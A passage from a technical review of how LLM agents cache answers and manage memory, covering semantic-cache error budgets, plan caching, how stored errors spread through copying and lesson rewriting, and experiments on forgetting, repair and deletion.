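Suppose the error budget is 1% and the estimated risk that a match is wrong is 5%. The cache then serves the stored answer one time in five, so the chance of serving a wrong answer is 0.2 × 5%, or 1%. Otherwise it calls the model and checks the stored answer against the new one, which adds a label for estimating that entry's risk. The guarantee holds if the curve has the right shape and the mix of requests doesn't change over time.

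vCache learns separately for each entry, which makes it conservative. An entry can't serve a hit until it has four labels of its own. For example, vCache called the model for "credit card for very bad credit" even though it held an answer to "credit cards for horrible credit", because that entry had no labels yet. In three streams of requests, 33% to 64% of decisions involved an entry with fewer than four labels, and vCache used only 12% to 55% of its error budget.

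Cui and colleagues' own system, Surplus, shares labels among paraphrases and allocates the budget across the whole stream, starting with the safest matches. It also sends a random sample of would-be hits to the model to estimate how many errors it is making. On the three streams, Surplus served 40% more hits than vCache. It stayed within budget in all 15 combinations of stream and budget tested, while vCache did so in 14.

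The ongoing checks matter when requests change. When requests arrived sorted by topic, a method that set a single threshold from the first tenth of the stream and never updated it went over a 1% budget by a factor of more than eleven.

### Matching keywords instead of whole requests

*Agentic Plan Caching* instead looks up plans by the kind of task a request describes. A small language model reduces each request to a keyword, such as "mean calculation" for "Compute the average of all numbers listed in an external document". If the store holds exactly that keyword, a small model adapts the stored plan to the new task. Otherwise, a large model makes a new plan. After a successful run, the system removes names and numbers from the plan and saves it as a template.

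This design aims to limit false hits. Two requests that mention the same company may look similar but call for different calculations, while requests about different companies may need the same plan. In the paper's comparison, keyword matching produced fewer false hits and fewer missed hits than measuring similarity between whole requests, across a range of thresholds.

On average, the method cut costs by 50.3% and kept 96.6% of the accuracy of an agent that always used the large model for planning. On FinanceBench, a set of questions about company reports, the researchers also tried accepting keywords that were merely similar:

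| Keyword match | Hit rate | Cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 46% | $1.86 | 85.5% |
| Similarity above 0.8 | 54% | $1.15 | 83.0% |
| Similarity above 0.6 | 64% | $0.93 | 77.0% |

Looser matching saved money but reduced accuracy. Matching on exact keywords may also have reduced accuracy somewhat. When the cache had room for only one plan and almost never produced a hit, the agent answered 92% of questions correctly, at a cost of $3.97.

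Agentic Plan Caching depends on the model choosing the same keyword for similar tasks. Basu tested a re-implementation on short requests to personal assistants, typically three to eight words long, and reports a result of 0% to 12%. It is unclear from the paper whether this is a hit rate or an accuracy. Basu also describes the method as one for web navigation, although the original tests covered financial reports, scientific papers, mathematics and general-assistant tasks. The result is therefore weak evidence about the original system, but inconsistent keywords are a plausible problem for short requests. A request such as "NVDA price?" contains little information on which to base a keyword, and language models often create new keys for the same thing, as the previous section described.

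Basu's remedy is to choose each key from a fixed list. A key combines an action with a target, and the system stores the remaining details separately. "Check email from Alice" gets the key `(retrieve_email, email)`, with Alice as a detail to fill in when the plan runs. A request about Bob's email gets the same key. A small classifier, trained on eight examples per key, makes the choice.

The classifier was right 91.1% of the time with eight possible keys, but only 55.3% on a harder test with 20. It can decline to choose when its confidence is low. On part of the harder test, a stricter confidence threshold raised its accuracy to 84.8%, but it then handled only 16.4% of requests.

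A fixed list can also cause false hits when its categories are too broad. In the harder test, "find a recipe", "get directions" and "recommend a movie" all belong under `search_web`. An agent that reuses one plan for all three could easily do the wrong thing even though the classifier chose the correct key.

### Checking names and terms after a semantic search

A hybrid lookup finds candidates by similarity, then checks that required details match. Chillara and colleagues' system, which builds marketing dashboards, first looks for an identical request. If there is none, it ranks stored requests by vector similarity and BM25, the word-overlap score. It then checks the required terms, so a candidate about `dda_revenue` fails if the new request concerns `ga4_revenue`, even though the two requests score 0.96.

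The required-terms check is essential because ranking alone can't reject a bad match. If the store holds only the DDA request, that request will rank first however poorly it matches.

The same system shows where exact keys work well. Out of 500 real requests, none exactly matched an earlier one, and 38.7% had a match by similarity. The system then turned the requests into structured specifications of the data and charts they needed. Of 4,841 lookups for chart components by specification, 83.1% found an exact match. Users often needed the same kind of chart even though they rarely worded their requests identically.

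Chillara and colleagues didn't measure whether the reused components were correct, or test the required-terms check separately. They note that a change to the charting software or data format could make stored components outdated.

Deciding which terms must agree can be difficult. "How do I pause my subscription?" and "How do I cancel my subscription?" are very similar, so an obvious rule is to require the same verb. Xin and Abouelseoud tested this rule on uncertain matches. Their software could identify the verbs in 63% of chat pairs but only 27% of search pairs. The rule also accepts "convert audio to video" as a match for "convert video to audio".

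Among chat pairs with matching verbs, the verifier's score fell from 0.86 to 0.77. A lower score is expected, because removing pairs with different verbs leaves a harder set to judge. Xin and Abouelseoud treat the drop as evidence against the rule, but it doesn't show that using both checks together would produce more wrong answers. They suggest requiring the action and its object to match, but haven't tested this.

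### How far a wrong entry reaches

All these checks test whether a stored answer fits a new request, but an answer that fits can still be false. In the benchmarks used for vCache, Surplus and the verifier, reuse generally counts as correct if the two requests belong to the same group of paraphrases, even if the stored answer is false. Comparing the stored answer with a new one from the model can reveal a mistake, unless the model makes the same mistake again.

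Better matching can spread a false answer further. Xin and Abouelseoud's chat data contains about 18 versions of each prompt on average. If a cache stores a false answer to one version, exact matching returns it only when someone repeats that wording, but a semantic cache that recognises every paraphrase could return it for all of them.

Semantic retrieval also makes conflicting entries easier to find. In the Lagos example, a semantic search might return both the wrong time zone and its correction, so the model would have a chance to detect the conflict. This benefit is lost if the cache returns only the closest match, as it is with exact-key lookup.

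Mullick and Tüzün measured how often a search returns an outdated record. Each such record in their test was labelled as replaced, cancelled or expired, which could warn the model not to rely on it. For 104 questions where such a warning mattered, a similarity search that returned five records included the outdated one 54 times. They then used the name lookup to find relevant attributes and added the outdated records filed under them. This raised the number to 85, while the average number of records returned across all questions rose only from 5 to 5.46. The stores were synthetic, and these figures don't measure whether the agent answered better.

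A warning also appeared beside an unmarked copy of the same outdated value in 35 of the 89 sets of search results the researchers examined. Marking every copy under the same key would fix only some of these cases, because 187 of the 272 unmarked copies they audited were under a different key from the marked record.

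## How a retrieved error is copied into new records

An agent can copy a wrong entry into new records just by using it. Suppose a hospital's agent answers questions by writing short programs that search the patient database. In March someone asks how many patients the hospital admitted that month. The program counts admissions, so it counts a patient who came in twice as two. The agent saves the question and the program as an episode.

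In April someone asks the same question about April. The lookup returns the March episode because the wording is almost identical, and the model changes the month but repeats the mistake. The store now holds two wrong episodes. In May the lookup can return both, which gives the model two examples with the same mistake.

### How closely agents copy past work

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied this process in three agents that retrieve past episodes as examples for the next task:

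- EHRAgent writes programs that answer clinicians' questions about hospital records. It did 2,392 tasks and retrieved four episodes for each.
- AgentDriver predicts a car's path over the next three seconds. It did 2,000 tasks and retrieved one episode for each.
- CIC-IoT Agent reads measurements of network traffic and picks the type of attack from a list. It did 1,200 tasks and retrieved three episodes for each.

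The three agents started with 100, 180 and 100 records in memory. In most of the experiments, all three ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The driving agent showed the same trends with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

Xiong and colleagues compared each new task with the retrieved one, and the new output with the stored output. For the hospital agent, they used software that detects plagiarised code to compare the outputs. The more similar the two tasks were, the more closely the agent copied the stored output, a pattern they call experience following.

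The paper's main plots show running averages over the whole sequence of tasks, so part of the trend could reflect other changes as the memory store grew. The hospital agent gives clearer evidence than the driving agent, because the paper's appendix describes the driving agent's output measure as a comparison with the true path, which would measure accuracy rather than copying.

When a new task is identical to a stored one, the lookup returns a complete answer. The model has nothing to adapt, so it can copy any error in the stored answer straight into the new one. A cache of finished answers is designed to work this way. Xiong and colleagues removed duplicate questions from the hospital tasks, so their results there come from tasks that were similar but not identical.

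### Four rules for saving an episode

Copying helps when the stored work is right, so its effect depends heavily on what the agent saves. Xiong and colleagues gave each agent the same starting records and compared four rules for what to save. The scores are percentages of tasks done correctly.

| What the agent saves | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fixed memory) | 16.89 | 40.53 | 60.25 |
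| Everything | 13.04 | 32.48 | 60.00 |
| Outputs that a language model approves | 31.35 | 37.03 | 60.67 |
| Outputs that pass a check against the truth | 38.86 | 50.94 | 63.33 |

Saving everything was the worst rule for all three agents. The hospital agent ended with 2,411 records and did worse than it did with its initial 100. The rule made little difference on network attacks.

A language model's approval helped far more on the hospital tasks than on driving. The hospital filter was only the agent's own signal that it had finished, yet the agent scored more than twice as high as when it saved everything. On driving, a model judged in a separate prompt whether the path was good, and the agent still did worse than one that saved nothing. The check against the truth uses the known answers to the test tasks in place of a careful human reviewer, so the last row shows roughly what a perfect reviewer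 could achieve. Few working agents have such a reviewer.

A simple calculation shows why filtering matters so much. Say the agent copies a retrieved record with probability $c$ and otherwise works alone, with an error rate of $e$. If a share $w$ of the records is wrong, the chance that the next output is wrong is

$$x = cw + (1-c)e$$

If $c$ = 0.8 and $e$ = 0.5, an agent whose store holds only correct records gets 10% of its tasks wrong. If it then saves everything, each new record is more likely to be wrong than the average record already in the store, so the error rate climbs towards 50%, the rate for an agent working alone.

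A filter that rejects four out of five wrong outputs and keeps all the right ones holds the error rate at about 12%. That is still slightly worse than the 10% for a fixed store of correct records. The driving agent showed the same pattern with a model as its judge. A growing store becomes more likely to hold a close match, and the calculation leaves out this benefit. This could explain why both filters beat the fixed store on the hospital tasks.

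### An error-free control

Saving everything could also hurt performance for reasons unrelated to errors, such as retrieving less suitable examples. To isolate the effect of errors, Xiong and colleagues ran a control for each rule on the driving tasks. The control agent retrieved the same records for each task, but with the true path in place of the stored one. Any difference in performance therefore comes from what the records contain, not from which records the agent retrieved.

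The agent did worse than its control from the start under every rule for saving new outputs. The gap widened over time when the agent saved everything or relied on a model's approval, which is consistent with errors causing further errors. When the agent saved only outputs that passed the check against the truth, the gap narrowed, and the agent overtook its control after roughly 2,000 tasks, possibly because its own successful paths were easier for it to reuse than the true ones.

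The control removes copied errors and fresh mistakes together, so it doesn't show how many of the wrong records were copies. In another test, the researchers added random noise to the paths in a fixed store, and performance dropped rapidly within 500 tasks. That agent saved nothing new, so the drop shows that bad examples harmed performance directly, not by being copied into new records.

### Deleting records by use and by usefulness

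If some wrong records will always get past the filter, the agent could remove them later. Xiong and colleagues tested one rule that removes rarely used records. For the hospital agent, the rule deletes any record that no lookup has returned during a period of 200 tasks.

Another rule removes records that accompany poor results. If the agent has retrieved a record for $m$ tasks, and those tasks scored $u_1, \ldots, u_m$, the store deletes the record when

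$$m \geq 5 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i \leq \beta$$

The threshold $\beta$ was 0.7 for the hospital agent when the scores came from the check against the truth. A combined rule uses both tests. Under the paper's formula, it would delete a record only if the record failed both. But in most cases the combined rule left fewer records than either rule alone, which is consistent with deleting any record that fails either test.

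Each cell below shows two scores, the first from using the check against the truth to decide what to save and delete, and the second from using a language model's judgement instead.

| Deletion rule | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.89 / 31.35 | 50.94 / 37.04 | 63.33 / 60.67 |
| Rarely used | 39.04 / 30.30 | 50.94 / 36.39 | 61.83 / 59.58 |
| Poor results | 42.65 / 32.04 | 51.81 / 34.02 | 67.67 / 53.08 |
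| Combined | 42.88 / 29.52 | 49.81 / 35.63 | 63.50 / 53.83 |

Deleting rarely used records saves space. With the check against the truth, it cut the hospital store from 1,012 records to 302 and hardly changed the score. But it doesn't correct errors, because a wrong record stays in the store if the agent retrieves it often.

Deleting records with poor results raised all three scores when the agent could check results against the truth. When a model judged the results instead, deletion lowered the network agent's score by 7.6 points and the driving agent's by 3.0. A judge that accepts bad records can also misjudge good ones, and deleting those does further harm.

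Even with a reliable judge, a record with a low average score may still be accurate, because the hospital agent retrieves four records at a time and all four receive the same score for the task. Xiong and colleagues found that many of the deleted hospital records described similar tasks but had little influence on the agent's output. Some of the gain may therefore come from removing unhelpful records rather than false ones. Any rule that judges records by successes and failures has this difficulty.

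### Forgetting by age

An agent that can't judge results can still discard entries by age. Hu and colleagues divide forgetting methods into three types, based on age, frequency of use, or importance. According to *AMV-L* (2026), most agent frameworks use age, typically by giving each entry a fixed time to live.

MemoryBank, which Zhong and colleagues published in 2024, uses a gradual version based on the forgetting curve of the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus. Memories fade with time and recover when the agent uses them. Edogun, Obigwe and Mehmood (2026), in *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory*, give a recent formula of this kind. For an ordinary fact, the weight after $t$ turns without use is

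$$w = e^{-\lambda t}, \qquad \lambda = 0.05\,e^{-0.15k}$$

where $k$ is the number of times a lookup has returned the fact. The fact leaves the working store when $w$ falls below 0.1. A fact that the agent never retrieves lasts 46 turns, while one it has retrieved ten times lasts 206 turns after its last use.

Under this rule, a wrong departure time that a user keeps asking about stays in memory longer than a correct fact that nobody mentions. Basic facts about the user's identity never fade, even if the system recorded them incorrectly. Fading also hides very little, because the system moves old facts to an archive that it searches on every query, and its default ranking ignores the weights.

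A memory system can't distinguish a false entry from an old true one by age alone. *ZenBrain* (2026) includes a test that stored 1,000 facts at the same moment and applied a pure Ebbinghaus forgetting curve. By day 7, none of the facts was retrievable. Because they were all the same age, the curve couldn't favor the correct ones.

*Caching for the Future* (2026) tested a memory system in which memories faded with age, at a rate that depended on their type. Removing the fading changed accuracy on facts, and on recognising outdated facts, by at most 1.3 percentage points, but it lowered the paper's measure of generalisation from 10.8 to 1.9 points.

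By contrast, the system in *What Should an Agent Forget?* (Li and Li, 2026) hides an old value from questions about the present only when a newer value fills the same slot, such as a person's employer. Switching this off reduced accuracy on questions about updated knowledge from 93.59% to 60.26%. The two experiments use different tests, but they suggest that recognising a replacement helps far more than deleting by age. The system also keeps the old value for questions about the past. Deletion by age would make those questions unanswerable.

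A more careful rule gives each fact its own shelf life. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) has an example of a cancer patient whose old and new treatments match a doctor's question equally well, with a similarity of 0.8 each. The method multiplies similarity by

$$\text{freshness} = e^{-(\text{age}/\tau)^{\kappa}}$$

where $\tau$ is the fact's shelf life and $\kappa$ sets the shape of the curve. The new treatment is 10 days old and has a shelf life of 98 days, so its freshness is 0.90 and its final score about 0.72. This can favour the current treatment over an earlier one. It wouldn't catch a genetic result that someone recorded wrongly, since genetic results rarely change and should have a long shelf life.

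Copying further weakens age-based rules. When the hospital agent copies its March mistake into an April episode, the new episode carries an April date, so an age limit may remove the March record but leave the same mistake in the April one. Later systems such as *FadeMem* (2026) add a language model that resolves conflicts between entries, separately from fading.

### Two routes from a wrong reply

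A wrong reply can also do harm without entering the store, because the user may believe it. Suppose an assistant says that a 7:00 flight leaves at 9:00. The memory system may save the wrong time. Even if it doesn't, the user may ask, "Can I have breakfast at home at 7:30, then?", which brings the mistake into the next turn.

In August 2026, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, separated these two routes. At turn 3 of a 15-turn conversation, they prepared a correct and a wrong reply that differed only in one fact. They then gave one of the two replies to the program that updates the memory, and one to the model that played the user and wrote the next question. This produced four versions of each conversation:

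| Version | Reply given to the memory updater | Reply given to the simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| $cc$ | Correct | Correct |
| $ec$ | Wrong | Correct |
| $ce$ | Correct | Wrong |
| $ee$ | Wrong | Wrong |

Let $Y$ be 1 if the error appears at a later turn and 0 if it doesn't, and let $\mathbb{E}$ stand for the average over conversations. The effects are

$$\text{Total} = \mathbb{E}[Y_{ee}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{cc}]$$

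$$\text{Memory} = \mathbb{E}[Y_{ec}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{cc}]$$

$$\text{Question} = \mathbb{E}[Y_{ce}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{cc}]$$

$$\text{Interaction} = \text{Total} - \text{Memory} - \text{Question}$$

If the error appeared in 2% of clean conversations, 50% with the memory route alone, 10% with the question route alone and 52% with both, the total effect would be 50 percentage points. The memory effect would be 48 points, the question effect 8, and the interaction −6. A negative interaction means the routes overlap, so both together raise the error rate by less than the sum of their separate effects.

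Xiao and colleagues ran the test with two models of 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 and OLMo 3. They started with 144 conversations and kept those in which the wrong reply had put the error into memory and the correct reply had not. This left 125 conversations for Qwen2.5 and 120 for OLMo 3. The results therefore describe what happens after a system saves an error, but not how often it saves one.

The error faded from ordinary conversation. Between one turn and 12 turns later, the total effect on replies fell from 0.584 to 0.040 for Qwen2.5 and from 0.642 to 0.067 for OLMo 3. But when the researchers asked directly about the fact, the error came back more often and for longer. A user who stops seeing a mistake may therefore wrongly conclude that it is gone.

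The memory route had the larger and longer-lasting effect on the store's contents and on answers to direct questions. The interaction was mostly negative or close to zero.

The design of the store also affected whether the error persisted. In the main experiment, a model rewrote one combined summary after every turn, and the error gradually dropped out of it. In a store that kept each turn as a separate entry, the wrong entry stayed. Rewriting can also introduce new errors, so a combined summary isn't necessarily safer overall.

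### Repairing the store and the conversation

Xiao and colleagues then tried to undo the error's effects in the conversations with Qwen2.5. They made a single repair before the third turn after the error and asked about the fact directly in the turns that followed. The residual error is how much more often, on average, the error still appeared than in a clean conversation.

| What they restored | Residual error | Reduction |
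|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.178 | |
| The conversation | 0.129 | 27.5% |
| The memory | 0.053 | 70.2% |
| Both | 0.003 | 98.3% |

Restoring the conversation means replacing the earlier messages and the last reply with those from the clean version. Restoring only the conversation left most of the error in place. Fixing only the memory worked much better, but the old messages still contained the mistake, and the system could use it or save it again. In the flight example, the assistant would need to both correct the stored time and tell the user that the flight leaves at 7:00.

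The researchers could restore a clean memory because they had created one for the experiment. A working assistant has no clean copy, so the 98.3% shows what a complete repair can achieve once someone knows the correct information.

### Planted errors in a long dialogue

In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) followed planted errors through long conversations that included images. They found questions the system answered correctly, then edited the records that held the evidence. A distortion replaced the needed fact with a plausible wrong value, and an omission removed it. As a control, they reordered the sentences in the same records without changing any facts. The system then continued to the end of the dialogue, merging new information into old records, and answered the questions again.

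Distorted values raised the system's failure rate on the questions from 2% in the control to 45%. At the end of the dialogue, 80% of the distorted values remained in memory. The system cited an altered record as evidence in 97% of its wrong answers. Omissions raised the failure rate by 25 percentage points.

Distortions raised failures by 68 points when no other source held the fact, but by only 10 points when another record or a saved image contained the answer. Other sources protect the agent only if they are right. The hospital agent's April and May episodes would all repeat the March mistake, so checking one against another would only seem to confirm it. Jiang and colleagues planted one error at a time, and they describe errors that agree across the whole memory as an unsolved problem.

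Jiang and colleagues also had the model check the memory behind its own wrong answers, without telling it the answers were wrong. In two thirds of the distortion cases, it found no fault because the answer matched the record. Entries planted by an attacker persist in the same way.

### Removing a wrong entry leaves a gap

Systems seldom delete wrong entries, although deletion is the obvious response. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found in *MemTrace* that deletions made up 1.02% of the add, update and delete operations in their logs of Mem0. The logs came from a version of Mem0 that still chose among those three operations.

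In *StateWise*, Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how much deleting stored records would help a coding agent. For example, the agent might have a record of a branch, a separate line of work in a software project, as unprotected. If the branch has since become protected, the agent may try to overwrite work that it should leave alone. The researchers ran 150 tasks in which they changed one record and kept everything else the same.

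| The record | Correct and safe outcomes | Tasks with an unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.7% | 0.0% |
| Corrupted | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| Removed | 45.3% | 9.3% |

Removing the corrupted record prevented more than three-quarters of the unsafe actions, but it recovered only 6.6 of the 42 points of lost performance because the agent still lacked the correct information.

The omission results in *MemDoctor* suggest the same thing. When no other source held the fact, removing it raised failures by 59 points, almost as much as replacing it with a wrong value, which raised them by 68 points.

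Blocking the action has a similar limit. When Peng and colleagues required approval for each proposed action, they saw no unsafe actions, but the agent reached the right outcome in only 36.0% of tasks. The corrupted record also stayed in the store, where the agent could retrieve it in later tasks.

The StateWise system looks for the record behind a risky action. It removes or changes one record at a time and checks whether the agent would then act differently. If so, it verifies the record by inspecting the project, or asks the developer about matters that only a person can decide. It then saves the corrected value and has the agent plan again.

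Starting from corrupted records, StateWise reached the right outcome in 93.3% of the tasks with no unsafe actions. It did better than the ordinary agent did when given a correct record, probably because it also checked other information before acting. The developer was simulated and could supply the right answer, and each task had only one planted fault, so real projects may be harder.

The correction also carried over to later work. Peng and colleagues ran 32 sequences of four tasks, clearing everything except the memory store between tasks. After a repair in the first task, the agent completed 92.7% of the later tasks correctly and safely. It completed 1.0% of them with the corrupted record left in place and none with no memory.

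Deletion is also risky when the system isn't sure which entry is wrong. Vinayaka (2026), in *When Should LLM Agents Forget?*, tested a filter that removes facts labelled as outdated. With perfect labels, the filter raised the accuracy of three language models by 18.6 to 23.0 points compared with keeping everything. With the least reliable labels tested, it lowered accuracy by about 18 points.

Vinayaka then compared the two ways a label can be wrong, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and 150 questions. When 20% of the labels were open to corruption, the filter still gained 18.0 points if the mistakes left outdated facts in place, but only 4.7 if they removed current ones. At 40%, it gained 10.7 points in the first case and lost 3.3 in the second, although that loss was small enough to be chance. The facts were synthetic, but the difference makes sense because a model that sees both an old and a new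 value can still choose the right one, while it can't choose a value that the filter has removed.

Even when the system deletes the right entry, it may also have to find the copies. Removing the hospital agent's March episode leaves the April and May episodes in the store, along with any lesson a model has drawn from them.

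## How errors arise when records are rewritten as lessons

The hospital agent kept making its counting mistake because it copied old episodes. Many agents also use a model to rewrite their episodes as lessons, which can introduce an error into the memory store even when every episode is correct.

Lessons can be more useful than raw records, which *Learning How to Remember* (2026) describes as long, noisy and inefficient to reuse. An episode mixes decisions worth repeating with file paths, identifiers and long tool outputs that matter only once, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026).

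A lesson can also draw on several tasks. *Use and Disuse* (2026) describes an agent in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The agent first stored one specific way of using a desk lamp. The method then worked with other kinds of object, and later rewrites kept the method without listing every kind. But a lesson can mislead if it leaves out the conditions under which the original method worked.

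### One rule for nineteen puzzles

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a model keeps rewriting its lessons. Many of its tests use ARC-AGI-style puzzles, where the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Each rule combines a way of choosing objects, such as "the largest" or "those inside a frame", with a change to them, such as recolouring. The model writes a short program that carries out the rule.

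At each update, the model receives its current lessons and new solutions, and returns a new list of lessons. It can keep an old lesson, write a new one, or merge several into one. The software drops any old lesson that the new list doesn't mention, so the model can delete a lesson by accident.

In one run, GPT-5.4 went through 19 puzzles ten times and updated its lessons after each puzzle. The puzzles covered six ways of choosing objects, and the model saw a correct program for each puzzle. After 190 updates, only one lesson remained: treat the largest object as a frame, erase it and everything outside it, and hollow out the objects inside.

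The researchers then gave the model a new puzzle whose rule was to erase every object of one colour. Without the lesson, GPT-5.4 wrote a correct eight-line program that passed on all ten test grids. With the lesson, it wrote a program that treated an object of that colour as a frame, looked for other objects inside it and failed on all ten grids. In the paper's illustrated example, nothing lay inside the frame, so the program returned an empty grid.

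The lesson was correct for some puzzles with frames, but it did harm because the model had grouped different kinds of puzzles under one rule without stating where it applied.

A rewrite can also drop a detail or invent a rule. GPT-5-mini rewrote 50 times a lesson about recolouring the largest object. The first version gave "max size" as the property to look for, but the last gave only a "numeric attribute". In another run, GPT-5.4 received both failed and successful programs and wrote a lesson about shifting the strokes of letter-like shapes, though none of the puzzles had such a rule. Zhang and colleagues traced the invented rule to a line of code in the failed programs that erased the leftmost cell of a row.

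### Losing track of who said it

A rewrite can also drop the source of a claim. An outside report that someone lives in Seattle may become the entry "The user lives in Seattle", which reads as though the user had said it.

In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this with 350 pairs of task histories. In each pair, the user stated a claim in one history, while in the other the same claim came from another source, such as an outside document or the assistant, and the user never endorsed it. The researchers combined seven sets of instructions for writing memories with seven models.

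In 48 of the 49 combinations, the model turned some unendorsed claims into entries that implied more authority than their source allowed. The remaining combination avoided this only because it stored none of the unendorsed claims. On average, 17.8% of the unendorsed claims gained authority in this way. The models stored only 26.0% of these claims, so about two-thirds of the ones they stored had gained authority in the rewrite.

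Better instructions greatly reduced these errors. When Zhan and colleagues required the model only to keep the claim, 55.8% of unendorsed claims gained authority. When they also required it to preserve the speaker, any uncertainty and any endorsement, the figure fell to 9.9%, and the model kept almost as many claims. A language model graded these tests.

### The same puzzles after ten rounds

Zhang and colleagues' best-known result comes from 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. The model wrote lessons from correct solutions to those puzzles, then tried the puzzles again with the lessons in its context. When it had updated the lessons after each puzzle for ten rounds, it solved 10 of the 19 (52.6%). When it wrote the lessons in a single pass over all the solutions, it solved all or nearly all of the puzzles. The paper's abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but the main text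 gives it as the success rate, which is closer to the plotted result.

The researchers chose these puzzles because the model had solved all of them, so some decline on a second attempt could be chance. Over ten repeats, which give a more reliable comparison, the model averaged 70.0% with lessons from a single pass and 55.8% with lessons updated after each puzzle. The single pass was therefore less safe than the original run suggested, but repeated updating was still clearly worse with the same evidence.

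They also ran a larger set of 33 puzzles ten times:

| Memory | Average success | Puzzles solved in at least one run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| Lessons after round 1 | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| Lessons after round 10 | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

This set includes only puzzles that the model solved at least half the time without memory, which favours the no-memory result. But that selection can't explain the drop from 55.1% to 38.5% between the first and tenth rounds.

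Context length doesn't explain the loss in accuracy either, since filling the prompt with up to 790,000 tokens of other puzzles lowered accuracy by less than four points. An automatically optimised prompt recovered part of the loss, raising one score from 47.9% to 66.3%. The gain came largely from instructing the model to treat the lessons as tentative hints and ignore them when they conflicted with the examples.

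### Agents that manage their own memory

To test whether the fixed update procedure was the problem, Zhang and colleagues also let agents decide how to manage their memory. They used OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent, with four models at their highest reasoning settings. The agents could inspect, revise and delete anything in the store. The scores below are for 50 test puzzles.

| Model | No memory | Peak | After 400 steps |
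|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four agents improved at first and then declined. Claude Sonnet 5 still finished eight points above its score without memory, while GPT-5.5 finished ten points below. At its peak, GPT-5.5 solved one more puzzle than it had without memory.

The peak is the best of several measurements, so luck probably exaggerates both the peak and the later decline somewhat. But GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each solved 11 fewer of the 50 puzzles than at their peaks, which would be a lot to attribute to luck.

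### Keeping the raw episodes

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the experience or the rewriting was at fault by running a control that kept the raw solutions. GPT-5.4 saw a stream of 400 puzzles with correct solutions, then attempted 50 new puzzles of the same kinds. It solved 38.6% without memory and 76.6% with the raw solutions as examples. With lessons that it rewrote after every puzzle, it solved only 43.2%.

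They then restricted what the model could do to its lessons:

| What the model could do | Accuracy after 400 puzzles |
|---|---|
| Rewrite old lessons | 43.2% |
| Add lessons, with the old ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep raw solutions and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Preventing edits helped, and so did letting the model delete whole lessons. Hiding the old lessons helped further because the model couldn't build on its earlier mistakes. The remaining gap suggests that some information is lost when a model first turns a solution into a lesson.

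Updating the lessons less often is a more practical remedy than hiding the old ones from the model. When the model rewrote its lessons after every 32 puzzles instead of after every one, its accuracy after 400 puzzles rose from 43.2% to 59.0%. A model that can't see its old lessons can't remove duplicates. With eight puzzles per update, it stored nearly five times as many entries as a model that could see them, and eventually exceeded the context window.

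Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping episodes and letting the agent choose when to write a lesson. Their agent soon filled its space for episodes and wrote few lessons. When it could use only its lessons, it did no better than with no memory, so most of the benefit came from the episodes. The evidence for letting the agent choose is mixed. In the ten-run comparison, doing so raised the final score from 43.2% to 49.0% with one puzzle per update, but lowered it with eight or 32.

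Records of past work also worked well outside the puzzles. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 mini completed 54% of tasks without memory and 90% with records of all its training runs. It completed 79% with ACE, a method that maintains a list of short lessons, and 65% with AWM, which writes reusable workflows. A model had summarised each record once, so the results compare one-time summaries with lessons that a model kept revising.

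### How a deleted lesson can return

Suppose a household agent stores the lesson "Put the egg on the table, then heat it." On its next task, it carries the egg to the table, has to pick it up again to heat it, and then succeeds. The store saves this run as a successful episode. Later, a model reads the episode and writes a new lesson: "When heating food, begin by placing it on the table."

*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a cycle called *error reproduction*. A faulty lesson affects what the agent does, the agent's actions are recorded as an episode, and a model uses that episode to write a new lesson containing the same error. This can happen even if the model doesn't see the old lesson.

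Deleting the old lesson doesn't end the chain. Let $S$ be the stored lessons, $M$ the stored episodes and $s_0$ the faulty lesson. After the deletion,

$$S_{\text{new}} = S \setminus \{s_0\}, \qquad M_{\text{new}} = M$$

The new lesson is still in $S$, and the episode is still in $M$. Deleting the new lesson too would remove the error from $S$, but a model could write the same lesson again from the episode. To prevent this, the system has to exclude the affected episodes from future rewriting or reject every faulty lesson drawn from them. It can find those episodes only if it recorded which lessons were in the context during each task.

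So far, the evidence that agents reproduce errors in this way is correlational. Wang and colleagues flagged a lesson if agents' success rate was at least five percentage points lower on tasks where they retrieved it than on tasks where they didn't. They then traced each new lesson to the episodes it was based on, and to the earlier lessons in the agent's context during those episodes. In most of six settings, a new lesson was more likely to be flagged if one of these earlier lessons had been flagged. The largest gap was 55 percentage points.

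This could happen without any error passing from one lesson to the next. For example, agents may retrieve the same group of lessons on hard tasks, which would make both the old and the new ones look harmful. Wang and colleagues don't report how many lessons were in each group, and they hadn't checked the totals against the detailed logs. They also gave an agent deliberately wrong lessons on 30 tasks. Its success rate was 20.0%, compared with 23.0% with no lessons and 40.0% with correct ones. That test measured only the immediate effect of the wrong lessons, not whether their errors passed into new ones.

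### Temporary guidance for each task

Wang and colleagues' alternative, Anti-Persistence, stores episodes but no lessons. Before each task, the agent retrieves similar episodes and either reads them directly, extracts useful actions from successes, writes a broader plan from successes, or writes warnings from failures. After the task, it saves the new episode and discards any guidance it wrote.

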